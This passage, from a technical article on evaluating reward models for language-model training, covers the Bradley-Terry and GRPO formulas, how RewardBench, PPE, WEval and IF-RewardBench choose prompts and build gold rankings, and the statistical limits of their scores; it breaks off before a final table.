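# Benchmarks for reward models: rank correlation with gold rankings and what aggregate scores hide

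## What a reward model does and what a benchmark must find out about it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use the scores to train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, or to choose which of several answers to show the user. A benchmark for reward models is a fixed test of those scores. Its makers collect prompts, gather several answers to each, decide which answers are better, and measure how often the scores agree with those decisions.

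Reward models exist because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful reply or a good short story. People can usually tell which of two replies they prefer, and a reward model can learn to score replies from many such choices. Lambert's online book on RLHF, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives. The method trains a language model to raise the score as a stand-in for what people want, so where the score is wrong, the language model learns the wrong behavior.

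### From preferences to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Hired labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36). The team then removed a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word from the network's internal state, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer together.

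The step from pairs to numbers relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a labeler prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

which simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's lead over B. For each pair, training tries to make the following loss small:

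loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. A's lead of 1 gives a predicted chance of 0.73 that a labeler prefers A. If the labeler did choose A, the loss is 0.31, and widening the lead to 3 would cut the loss to 0.05. If the labeler chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the next training step raises B's score and lowers A's.

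The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general result in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A single score therefore means nothing on its own. Scores for answers to different prompts are not comparable either, so the benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt.

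### Scalar models, generative models and judges

This kind of model is called a scalar reward model, or in much of the literature a "discriminative" one. In the usual design, which *RRC* (2026) describes, a language model processes the prompt and answer together, and a linear projection maps the last layer's internal state to one number. This is fast, but the score comes with no explanation, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts the single opaque output among the design's main weaknesses.

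A generative reward model instead writes text, such as a critique followed by a grade that a program extracts. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common version is the judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare answers. Developers train some generative models further for this job, and these count as dedicated reward models, as scalar models do. Some papers call every model they test a judge, whether or not it was trained for the purpose.

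The difference affects how much computation is needed as well as quality. A scalar model scores 64 answers in 64 passes, one per answer, while a judge that compares two answers at a time would need 2,016 comparisons to cover every pair.

### What developers do with the scores

The policy is the language model that the reward model's scores train or steer. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. A developer draws N answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) names best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning as the two typical ways of optimizing against a reward model.

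Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model if people have labeled the pairs, but a reward model can also label them. The trained policy can also serve as a reward model. Its implicit score for an answer is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model.

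*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that alternates between sampling from the policy and updating it. For language models, the reward model scores each sampled answer, and a second network, the value model, predicts that score. Answers that score above the prediction become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point because the reward model's scores are less trustworthy for answers unlike those it learned from.

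Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the method first appeared, describes sampling a group of answers to one question (64 in its experiments), scoring them all, and computing for each

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) illustrates this with four attempts at a math question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so training reinforces the two right answers and suppresses the two wrong ones.

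Right-or-wrong scores leave little room for ranking errors, but a reward model's graded scores leave more. In a hypothetical example, two reward models score the same four answers and agree on the best one, but the second model ranks the other three in the opposite order from the first.

| Answer | Score, first model | Advantage | Score, second model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 4 | +1.34 | 4 | +1.34 |
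| Second best | 3 | +0.45 | 1 | −1.34 |
| Third best | 2 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 1 | −1.34 | 3 | +0.45 |

The two models give the same result in best-of-4 sampling, because both pick the best answer. Under GRPO, the second model trains the policy toward the worst answer and strongly away from the second best. The second model's pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs it orders correctly, is three out of six, no better than chance.

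Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) use this mismatch in *IF-RewardBench* to argue for a new kind of benchmark. In their view, training depends on how a reward model orders several answers, which tests of its top choice alone do not measure. This is right but incomplete, because GRPO also uses the gaps between scores. If the first model had given scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1, its ranking would still be perfect. But the mean would be 4, so the second-best answer would get a negative advantage, which a test of order alone cannot detect.

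### Why developers want a cheaper test

The direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and see whether the policy gets better. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the ultimate test, but "prohibitively expensive". They ran it for nine reward models and give cost as the reason for not testing more. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model made by Meta. They then used each reward model's scores to build a separate set of training pairs, with the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and an answer from a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one, and trained a policy on each set with DPO. To compare the nine policies, they put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Over six days they collected 12,190 votes on these policies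 and a few models not trained in the experiment. As Frick and colleagues acknowledge, the results cover only one starting model and one training method.

Testing a reward model with best-of-N sampling takes much less compute than testing it with PPO, because every reward model can score the same stored answers, whereas PPO needs fresh ones throughout each run. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling and only 17 with PPO. A benchmark takes even less compute. If its score predicted the result of training, a developer could discard weak reward models in an afternoon and run training with only the few that remain.

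### From pairs to rankings

Before 2024, developers mostly tested a reward model on human preferences held back from its training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that its reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose preferences were not in the training data with 69.6% accuracy. When people disagree this often, it is hard to tell whether a reward model's measured errors come from the model or from noisy labels.

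Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench* from prompts with two answers each, one chosen and one rejected. They looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a false statement. In their view, a good reward model should get such pairs right every time. The model scores each answer separately, and it wins if the chosen answer gets the higher score. The benchmark reports the percentage of wins, called pairwise accuracy. Random scoring gets 50%.

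The 2,985 pairs fall into four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) sets a thorough, correct reply against a weaker one.
- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and polished replies that answer a slightly different instruction.
- Safety (740) rewards refusing dangerous requests, and also rewards answering harmless ones that happen to contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code and correct mathematics with faulty mathematics.

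A fifth section, Prior Sets, adds about 17,000 pairs from older preference data at half weight because their labels are noisy. The sections differed greatly in difficulty. The leading open model in the paper scored 89.0 overall, with 96.9 on Chat and 76.8 on Chat Hard. The third-place model scored 99.4 on Chat and 65.1 on Chat Hard.

RewardBench appeared in March 2024, and its pair format became the usual one. In 2025 Malik and colleagues replaced the pair with a choice among four answers, normally one right and three wrong, across six domains. Random choice gets 25%, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. New prompts account for some of the drop, but the format is also harder. A model that wins each comparison 80% of the time would win all three of a set of independent comparisons only 51% of the time. Choosing one of four answers still doesn't test how the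 model orders the three wrong ones, so several benchmarks from 2026 have it rank a whole group. Wen and colleagues use about seven answers per prompt, and *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses five per writing task. For prompts with images, *You Only Judge Once* (2026) has people rank eight answers from best to worst. Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau, which counts correctly and wrongly ordered pairs, then replace simple accuracy.

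### The parts of a benchmark

Benchmark designers face the same six decisions whatever the format. The right-hand column shows what Lambert and colleagues chose for the original RewardBench.

| Part | What the designers decide | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Which kinds of request to cover | Four sections, largely from existing test sets |
| Candidate responses | Which answers the reward model has to order | Two per prompt |
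| Gold ranking | Which order counts as correct | One chosen answer above one rejected answer, verified by people |
| Metric | How to measure agreement with the gold ranking | Pairwise accuracy |
| Averaging rule | How to turn many results into one number | Weighted average of the section scores |
| Validation | How to check that the number predicts results in use | Left to later work |

*RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark's launch announcement from the research institute Ai2, lists the link between reward-model scores and the performance of trained policies (the last row) as a question for future research. Failures in the other rows can be harder to see. For example, if one gold pair in ten has its labels reversed, a flawless reward model scores 90%, and one that has learned the same mistakes as the labels scores higher.

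## Choosing prompts: task categories and types of requirement

The makers of a benchmark can classify a prompt by task category, the kind of work it asks for, and by its requirements, the separate demands an answer has to meet. For example, a request for a cover letter of at most 150 words, in a formal tone, that mentions two previous jobs is a practical writing task with requirements on length, style and content. Most benchmarks for reward models divide their prompts only by task.

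Whether a benchmark groups prompts by task category or by type of requirement determines which faults it can reveal. A reward model might pick the right answer 50% of the time when the answers differ in whether they keep to a length limit, and 90% of the time otherwise. If such length cases make up a fifth of every task category, the model scores 82% on letters, stories and reports alike, and these scores don't reveal the problem with length. Grouping the same results by requirement type would give 50% for length and 90% for the rest.

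Prompts are also worth dividing by task because people's preferences change with the situation, as *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues. Users like a concise answer when they want a summary, but not necessarily when they want a story. A request about violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while one about self-harm also calls for care.

Some reward model benchmarks cover many kinds of task, including RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues. Others focus on one kind. Ren and colleagues built WEval for writing, and Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench for instruction following, which means doing exactly what a prompt demands.

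| Benchmark | Size | Division by task | Division by requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Six domains | None, but one domain tests an added requirement |
| PPE | 16,038 answer pairs with human votes, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers | Overlapping categories, and five older tests | None |
| WEval | 2,750 instructions | Five writing categories | Four types |
| IF-RewardBench | 842 instructions | None, but three forms of conversation | Seven types with 54 subtypes |

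### Where the prompts come from

Benchmark makers take prompts from real conversations, reuse older tests or write new prompts. About 70% of RewardBench 2 comes from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. Malik and colleagues sorted these prompts by hand, with a topic classifier, and with QuRater, a model that rates text. They assembled about 3,000 prompts and cut them to 1,865. The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset about when a model should refuse. The team wrote the 102 prompts in the smallest domain with help from AI models.

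Malik and colleagues wanted unseen prompts because developers use public tests to measure the finished policy. If a reward-model benchmark contains questions from one of these tests, a developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score has partly picked it for those questions. A good result for the policy on that test is then weaker evidence of general ability. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used tests and made sure none overlapped. This protection weakens with time, since anyone can train on a benchmark once it is public.

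PPE mixes real conversations with older tests. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, choosing them so that 20 language models appeared equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as potentially harmful. They then sampled 16,038 answer pairs, which 6,120 people had voted on.

The other half of PPE reuses five tests whose answers a program can check: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (instruction following). Malik and colleagues object that this reuse risks the contamination they themselves tried to avoid. Frick and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage but say that anyone can collect fresh votes or add other tests.

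They also filtered these prompts by difficulty. Four language models each answered up to 500 prompts from every test, 32 times per prompt. The team dropped prompts whose 32 answers were all right or all wrong, because a reward model could not be tested on choosing a right answer over a wrong one. In most cases they also dropped prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% right answers, partly because a language model can guess the right multiple-choice answer after nonsensical reasoning. Up to 128 prompts per language model remained for each test.

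This filter makes the benchmark depend on the four models used, all small models released in 2024 by Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A stronger policy may always correctly answer a question that these models got right half the time. The question would then be of little use for measuring how well a reward model would guide that policy.

IF-RewardBench went through the heaviest filtering. Wen and colleagues began with about 24,600 instructions from 14 older tests, from real use, and from a language model that added requirements to easy prompts. They had language models score each instruction for quality and complexity, then grouped similar instructions to pick a representative subset. People removed instructions that had ambiguous or inconsistent requirements or that needed image generation or highly specialized knowledge, which left 3,978. Balancing the number and type of requirements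 reduced the set to 2,459, and 842 remained after the team collected and checked the answers.

Of the final 842 instructions, 538 come from older tests, 204 from real use and 100 from the language model. Because so many came from older tests, Wen and colleagues needed new prompts to check whether the benchmark's scores predict results in use. They sampled 300 from a chat platform and removed near-duplicates. Balancing the requirement types gives rare ones a larger share of the benchmark than they have in everyday prompts, so an average over the benchmark does not estimate how often a judge errs in ordinary use.

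### Sorting by task

The domains of RewardBench 2 vary widely in size:

- Focus (495 prompts) sets an answer to the user's question against answers to slightly different questions.
- Factuality (475) tests whether the reward model notices false statements.
- Safety (450) tests whether it prefers the right choice between refusing and complying.
- Math (183) covers open-ended questions from school geometry to college calculus.
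- Precise Instruction Following (160) adds one exact requirement to a user's question.
- Ties (102) has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow.

These domains are defined in different ways. Math is a subject, but Focus and Factuality each describe a flaw in the wrong answers. One Factuality prompt asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, but it could have gone into Focus if its wrong answers had been off-topic. A developer can therefore learn from a low Factuality score which flaw the reward model misses, but not on which topics.

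PPE's categories overlap, so one prompt can count as hard, instruction-following and math. Of the pairs that people voted on, 5,195 have hard prompts, 4,583 have instruction-following prompts and 2,564 have math prompts. A mistake on a hard math problem lowers two scores, so weak results in both categories may come from the same prompts. Frick and colleagues also report scores by language. English accounts for 8,842 of the pairs, and Chinese, Russian, German, Korean and Japanese together account for 4,829. The remaining 2,367 pairs cover at least 115 languages, with an average of about 20 pairs each.

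Zhou and colleagues divide tasks more finely. Their benchmark, RMB, tests helpfulness with 37 scenarios grouped under 12 tasks, and harmlessness with another 12 scenarios. It has roughly 3,200 prompts, drawn mainly from English WildChat prompts, or about 65 per scenario on average. Even these scenarios are defined by what the user asks for and do not separate the requirements within a prompt.

WEval's five categories are creative writing, structured plans, long academic writing, discussion, and practical writing such as letters and manuals. Ren and colleagues had to find examples in three collections with more than 1.6 million conversations between them, far too many to read. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar lists. For each category, annotators picked ten good prototype prompts. The average of the ten embeddings is the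 category's center, c. The relevance of a new prompt with embedding v is its cosine similarity to that center:

similarity = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

For the top of the fraction, we multiply the two lists number by number and add the products. For the bottom, we treat the lists as arrows and multiply their lengths, so that only their directions affect the score. Suppose that embeddings had two numbers and the center were (3, 4). A prompt at (4, 3) would be close to the category, with a score of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while one at (4, −3) would be unrelated to it, with a score of (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.

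The result depends heavily on the ten prototypes. If all ten creative prompts asked for short stories, a request for a limerick might fall far from the center. Embeddings also reflect subject matter, so a factual question about a novelist could land near creative writing. Human sorting can catch such cases. Three annotators assigned each instruction to the category that best matched its main purpose, and a majority vote settled disagreements.

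### Sorting by requirement

The Precise Instruction Following domain of RewardBench 2 adds requirements such as "Answer without the letter u" to real questions. Malik and colleagues removed pairings that made no sense, such as a rule about variable names attached to a question unrelated to code. They also dropped the strictest rules about words because those rules made the answers worse in other ways. The domain has one score for all its requirements, so a reward model that can check rules about emojis but not forbidden letters can get the same score as one with the opposite weakness.

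For WEval, Ren and colleagues had a language model add five requirements to each user's question without changing the question. The model labeled each requirement as content, style, format or length. A content requirement might be to include a counterargument with a rebuttal, and a length requirement might be to reserve 30% of the text for the conclusion. The five requirements had to be specific, could not conflict and could not all be of the same type.

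The size of WEval is less clear than that of the other benchmarks. Ren and colleagues count 2,750 instructions and 13,750 requirements, but also 2,750 answers, at five per query. That implies 550 separate queries, so they probably count five versions of each. If so, a writing category has 110 queries on average.

Wen and colleagues use seven requirement types. Several of them cut across WEval's four:

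| Type in IF-RewardBench | Example | Closest type in WEval |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | At most 1,000 words | Length |
| Format | The whole answer in JSON, a data format | Format |
| Content | Includes a given keyword | Content |
| Linguistic | Uses metaphor and parallelism | Style |
| Style | Tells the story in the first person | Style |
| Situation | Speaks as Churchill near the end of the Second World War | Style |
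| Action | Refuses instructions about religion | None |

A score for "style" would therefore mean different things in the two benchmarks. A requirement can also belong to more than one type. "Use at least two metaphors" is about both number and language. WEval gives it one label, so readers can't tell from an error whether the reward model miscounted or failed to recognize a metaphor. Wen and colleagues asked annotators to mark every type that applied, so one error can lower the results for two types.

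They also group their instructions by where the requirements appear. In 393 instructions, a single message contains all the requirements, 5.5 on average. Another 202 are longer conversations, in which a requirement from an earlier message may still apply. The last 247 have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes priority over what the user says.

### How requirements combine

Requirements also differ in how they depend on one another. IF-RewardBench takes four composition types from an earlier test, ComplexBench:

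- Single: the prompt makes one demand, such as to summarize a news article.
- And: several demands hold at once, such as a summary in bullet points and within 100 words.
- Chain: the answer completes several tasks in order, such as giving the year of the Mona Lisa, then its background, then its influence.
- Selection: a condition decides which demand applies, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it does not.

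Prompts can also nest these types. In a chain, a requirement may apply to only one part of the answer, so a program has to find that part before checking it. In a selection, the correct requirement depends on a fact. If a prompt asks for a description of a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise, a description of the Mona Lisa should be in Chinese, because the painting shows no animal. A judge that favors an English answer because the word "English" appears in the prompt will reward the wrong one. WEval mainly tests the "and" type, because its five added requirements must all hold at once.

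Checking an answer requirement by requirement first requires turning the prompt into a checklist. Wen and colleagues reused existing checklists where they could and had a language model draft the others. Annotators then corrected them all. Each item had to make sense by itself and come from the prompt. Annotators removed demands from earlier messages that no longer applied, as well as vague items, such as a demand to satisfy everything above.

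One of their examples shows how much the splitting matters. The system prompt demands exactly one sentence, in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation, and demands at least two sentences in single quotation marks. Because the system prompt has priority, the checklist contains three items:

1. The whole answer is in double quotation marks.
2. The answer has fewer than two sentences.
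3. The answer has at least one sentence.

An answer that instead obeys the user fails the first two items but passes the third, so it meets one of three requirements. If the checklist had kept "exactly one sentence" as a single item, the same answer would have met neither of the two requirements. No item requires the answer to be about Algiers, so one sentence about the weather, in double quotation marks, would pass all three checks. Wen and colleagues' guidelines count the basic task as a requirement, so the list should have included it.

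### What the taxonomies leave out

RewardBench 2 has no programming domain, although the original RewardBench tested code. RewardBench 2's Safety domain omits four CoCoNot categories, including subjective questions and requests that treat the model as a person, because people disagree about how a model should behave in these cases. PPE has no safety category, and the moderation filter removed many of the prompts that could have been used for one.

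WEval covers only writing, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that its range of requirement types is limited. Its added requirements could not conflict, so it does not test whether a reward model prioritizes the right requirement when two conflict. IF-RewardBench does test this, but it does not sort prompts by subject, so it cannot show whether a judge checks format less reliably in a legal letter than in a story.

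Sorting prompts by type of requirement also favors requirements that users state. Few users who ask for a cover letter say that it must not include jobs they never held, but a letter that does is useless. The Factuality domain of RewardBench 2 tests for that kind of failure, although it doesn't classify prompts by type of requirement.

### How quickly small groups become unreliable

Since each way of sorting misses something, the obvious remedy is to use both and report a score for every combination of task and requirement. The obstacle is sample size. The standard error is the typical amount by which a score would vary if the makers drew another set of similar prompts. For a share p of right choices among n independent prompts, it is

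standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The top model on RewardBench 2 scores 66.3% on the 160 prompts of Precise Instruction Following, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 74%. Another leading model scores 61.9%, which is 4.4 points lower and amounts to seven fewer correct answers. Both models judge the same prompts, so the gap depends only on those that exactly one model gets right. If the first model alone is right on 27 prompts and the second alone on 20, the standard error of the gap is √(27 + 20 − 7²/160) / 160, or 4.3 points, which is about as large as the gap itself.

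The error grows quickly as the groups shrink. The table assumes 66% accuracy throughout. The second-to-last row divides the 160 prompts evenly among WEval's four requirement types, and the last row also divides them evenly among its five writing categories.

| Group | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 3.7 |
| Average RMB scenario | 65 | 5.9 |
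| One requirement type | 40 | 7.5 |
| One requirement type in one writing category | 8 | 16.7 |

With eight prompts, a reward model that is right 66% of the time in the long run could easily score 50% or 88%. Giving each of the 20 combinations 160 prompts would take 3,200 prompts, more than RewardBench 2 has in total.

A benchmark can cover more requirements with the same number of prompts if each prompt has several. IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions with 5.4 requirements each, or about 4,500 requirements. Crossing its three forms of conversation with its seven requirement types gives 21 groups of about 216 requirements on average. Adding the four composition types makes 84 groups of about 54. The groups are uneven, so some are much smaller.

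Each instruction also comes with about seven answers, but these give less information than seven independent answers would, because a requirement that is hard to check in one answer is probably hard to check in the others. If the results for m answers to the same prompt have a pairwise correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent results. For seven answers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.75.

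## Where the gold ranking comes from

A gold ranking is the order that a benchmark treats as correct. It can be partial, leaving some pairs of answers unordered. The benchmarks described so far get their gold rankings from users' votes, programs that check answers, answers spoiled on purpose, human verdicts on each requirement, and prompts with some requirements deleted.

### Votes from users

PPE's 16,038 answer pairs come from votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two answers to their own prompt or declare a tie. The chosen answer ranks above the other, and Frick and colleagues leave out ties when they compute accuracy. They favored answers from strong models already trained on human preferences, because they expected reward models to find such answers harder to tell apart.

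The voter is the person who asked the question and so knows what a useful answer would be. But each pair gets only one vote, so a careless click can't be distinguished from a considered choice. Frick and colleagues rely on having many voters to limit this noise. The exact number is uncertain because they report the same count, 6,120 voters, for these pairs and for the separate votes on their trained policies.

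A large crowd makes the overall score more stable, but noisy votes still shrink the differences between reward models. Suppose that a share e of the votes goes against the answer most people would prefer, and that these votes have nothing to do with the reward model's own mistakes. A reward model that picks the generally preferred answer with probability a then agrees with the votes at a rate of

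a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If e is 0.2, a reward model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. The gap falls from ten points to six, and detecting it takes more pairs.

Voters also share some preferences, and collecting more votes doesn't cancel those out. A baseline from Frick and colleagues that simply picks the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of the votes, but it picks the right answer only 46% of the time on PPE's questions with checkable answers. Some of the voters' preference for length is probably reasonable, since a longer answer can contain more help. But a vote doesn't show whether the visitor chose the longer answer for that help or just for its length.

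### Answers that a program can check

In the other half of PPE, a program marks each of a model's 32 answers to a prompt as right or wrong. It runs code on test cases and checks mathematics with a symbolic solver, so that 1¾ and 7/4 count as the same answer. Frick and colleagues also changed the prompts to get more varied answers. For example, some models wrote almost the same code every time, so they asked for comments explaining each part.

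The gold ranking puts every right answer above every wrong one, but it doesn't order the right answers among themselves or the wrong ones among themselves. If k of the 32 answers are right, the ranking orders k(32 − k) of the 496 possible pairs, or at most 256. To make the test practical for judges, Frick and colleagues also drew five pairs of one right and one wrong answer from each prompt.

The main advantage of this method is that the wrong answers are natural errors, made by a model attempting to answer correctly, as it would during training. Style also doesn't affect the program's verdicts. However, the program checks only the final result, which is a weakness on multiple-choice questions. GPQA, the science test, offers four options, so a model that guesses blindly will get about 8 of its 32 answers right. That 25% is well above the usual 10% cutoff, so the prompt would normally stay.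 It would have 8 × 24 = 192 gold pairs, each ranking a lucky guess above an unlucky one. A reward model that judged the reasoning would have no basis for agreeing with these rankings.

Malik and colleagues use programs to check answers in the Precise Instruction Following domain of RewardBench 2. In one example, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics" and requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. The benchmark keeps one answer that passes the check and three that fail. Of the six possible pairs, the gold ranking therefore orders only the three that include the passing answer.

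The program checks only the added requirement. It would pass a bad explanation of "politics" with an emoji after each sentence and fail an excellent one without emojis, and it is unclear which should win. To avoid this, Malik and colleagues took all four answers from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar, and checked every set by hand to make sure the passing answer was not worse in other ways.

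Questions in the Math domain come from real users and have no answer key, so several models answered each question five times, and the most common result became the key. A small language model then compared the answers with the key. The most common result can be wrong on a hard question, and the small model sometimes misjudged whether two results matched, so the team verified every set by hand.

### Deliberately spoiled answers

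When no program can check an answer, a benchmark maker can have a model generate a bad one deliberately. For the Focus domain of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had a language model rewrite each user's prompt slightly, and they used answers to the altered prompts as the wrong answers. One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong answers could each be a good essay on a different question, since they discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, its effects on the environment, and changes in American public opinion.

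The team checked that this method works but did not check every set, so some of the wrong answers may partly answer the original question. For instance, an essay on American opinion about the bomb could easily include the main arguments on both sides.

The Factuality domain mixes natural errors with planted ones. To plant errors, Malik and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models to make subtle factual mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the team built sets of one accurate and three inaccurate answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The team discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed.

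This filter removes many labeling mistakes, but it can't catch an error that both models miss. An answer with such an error can be labeled as the correct one, and a reward model that scores it lower because of the error will lose the point. The filter also tends to remove the hardest cases, since two strong models are most likely to disagree on those.

Frick and colleagues object to deliberately spoiled answers in general, because planted errors may not resemble the errors models make by themselves. Malik and colleagues found some support for this when they built versions of Factuality with natural errors only, planted errors only, and both. Reward models did worst on the version with only natural errors. One planted error, a "bat-smacking bonus" in an answer about cricket, might look suspicious even to a reader who knows nothing about the sport. Natural errors alone would have given too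 few prompts, so the team combined 213 natural cases with 269 planted ones. A good Factuality score therefore partly measures how well a reward model spots planted errors.

In the Safety domain, the team had trouble getting bad responses because most recent models handled the requests correctly. The team therefore added weaker models, including one with deliberately few safeguards, and used system prompts to get others to comply with harmful requests.

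### Human verdicts on each requirement

To build IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues had a language model write eight answers to each instruction. Two annotators, from a group of 22 students and graduates who had passed a qualifying test, separately marked whether each answer met each of the instruction's requirements. They counted a partly met requirement as failed. An inspector reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other cases. For the 218 of the final 842 instructions that came from three of the older tests, the team used those tests' checking programs instead of annotators.

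The simplest way to turn these verdicts into a ranking would be to count how many requirements each answer meets. Wen and colleagues chose a stricter rule, Pareto dominance. Let j(A, k) be 1 if answer A meets requirement k and 0 if it does not. Answer A ranks above answer B only if

j(A, k) ≥ j(B, k) for every requirement k, and j(A, k) > j(B, k) for at least one k

In other words, A must meet everything that B meets and at least one thing more. Suppose that three cover letters have to satisfy four requirements:

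| Requirement | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 150 words | Yes | No | No |
| Formal tone | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions two previous jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Includes a phone number | No | Yes | No |
| **Requirements met** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A and B both rank above C, but the rule can't order A and B. A count would put A first, which assumes that a short, formal letter without a phone number is better than a long, informal one with a number. An employer who wants to call the applicant might prefer B.

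This cautious rule leaves many pairs unordered, especially when a prompt has many requirements. If two answers each had a 75% chance of meeting any given requirement, independently of the others, the rule would order 52% of pairs with five requirements and only 23% with ten. It leaves out the pairs in which a reward model has to weigh one requirement against another.

Two annotators then reviewed every pair that the rule had ordered. They removed a pair if both answers broke the same requirement but the lower-ranked one broke it less badly. They also removed pairs in which the lower-ranked answer was better written, or in which the answers differed greatly in style or format. Only the 71.2% of pairs that both annotators approved stayed in the benchmark.

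This left 9,145 ordered pairs, or about 11 per instruction, which is roughly half of the possible pairs among the seven or so answers that remained for each. Wen and colleagues call the result a preference graph, in which each answer is a point and an arrow leads from the worse answer to the better one. The review makes the gold order more reliable, but it also removes pairs in which the better-written answer follows the instructions less well. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of how a judge handles that conflict.

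To measure how well the annotators agreed, Wen and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the first round, the two annotators agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. These figures imply that they would have agreed on 76% of verdicts by chance. Chance agreement is this high because most answers met most requirements, so both annotators usually said "yes". In the later review, the annotators agreed with the final verdicts 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87.

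Agreement improved less than the rise in kappa makes it appear. Disagreement fell from 8% to 5%, and if chance agreement had stayed at 76%, kappa would have risen only to 0.79. The rest of the increase comes from a drop in chance agreement to about 62%. That drop is consistent with the final set of answers, which meet 74.6% of their requirements, so a guess of "yes" is less likely to be right. The reviewers could also see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, so the second kappa does not measure agreement between independent judgments.

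Wen and colleagues also checked whether longer answers tended to win. The preferred answers average 1,276 characters and the others 1,248, and the preferred answer is the longer one in 49.35% of pairs. A judge that always chose the longer answer would do no better than chance on this benchmark, but would match 59.8% of PPE's votes. The check covers only the benchmark as a whole, so longer answers could still win more often when the prompt sets a minimum length and less often when it sets a maximum.

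### Requirement dropout

IF-RewardBench cost about $15,000 to build, or $18 per instruction. Ren and colleagues avoid most of this expense in WEval with requirement dropout, which means deleting requirements from a prompt before a model answers it. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, answers each query five times. The first prompt contains the question and all five added requirements, and the other four keep the question but drop one, two, three and four requirements at random.

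The gold ranking orders the five answers by how many requirements were deleted from their prompts. The answer to the full prompt comes first, and the answer to the prompt with four deletions comes last. The reward model has to recover this order by judging all five answers against the full list of requirements. The method orders all ten pairs of answers without anyone having to read them.

This works only if an answer written without a requirement is less likely to meet it. DeepSeek-R1 may meet a deleted requirement by chance, for example by using a formal tone without being asked, and it may miss a requirement it did see. Suppose it meets each requirement independently, with a 90% chance if it sees the requirement and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The average number met falls by half a requirement with each deletion, from 4.5 to 2.5. The table shows how often the answer to the full prompt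 would meet more requirements than another answer.

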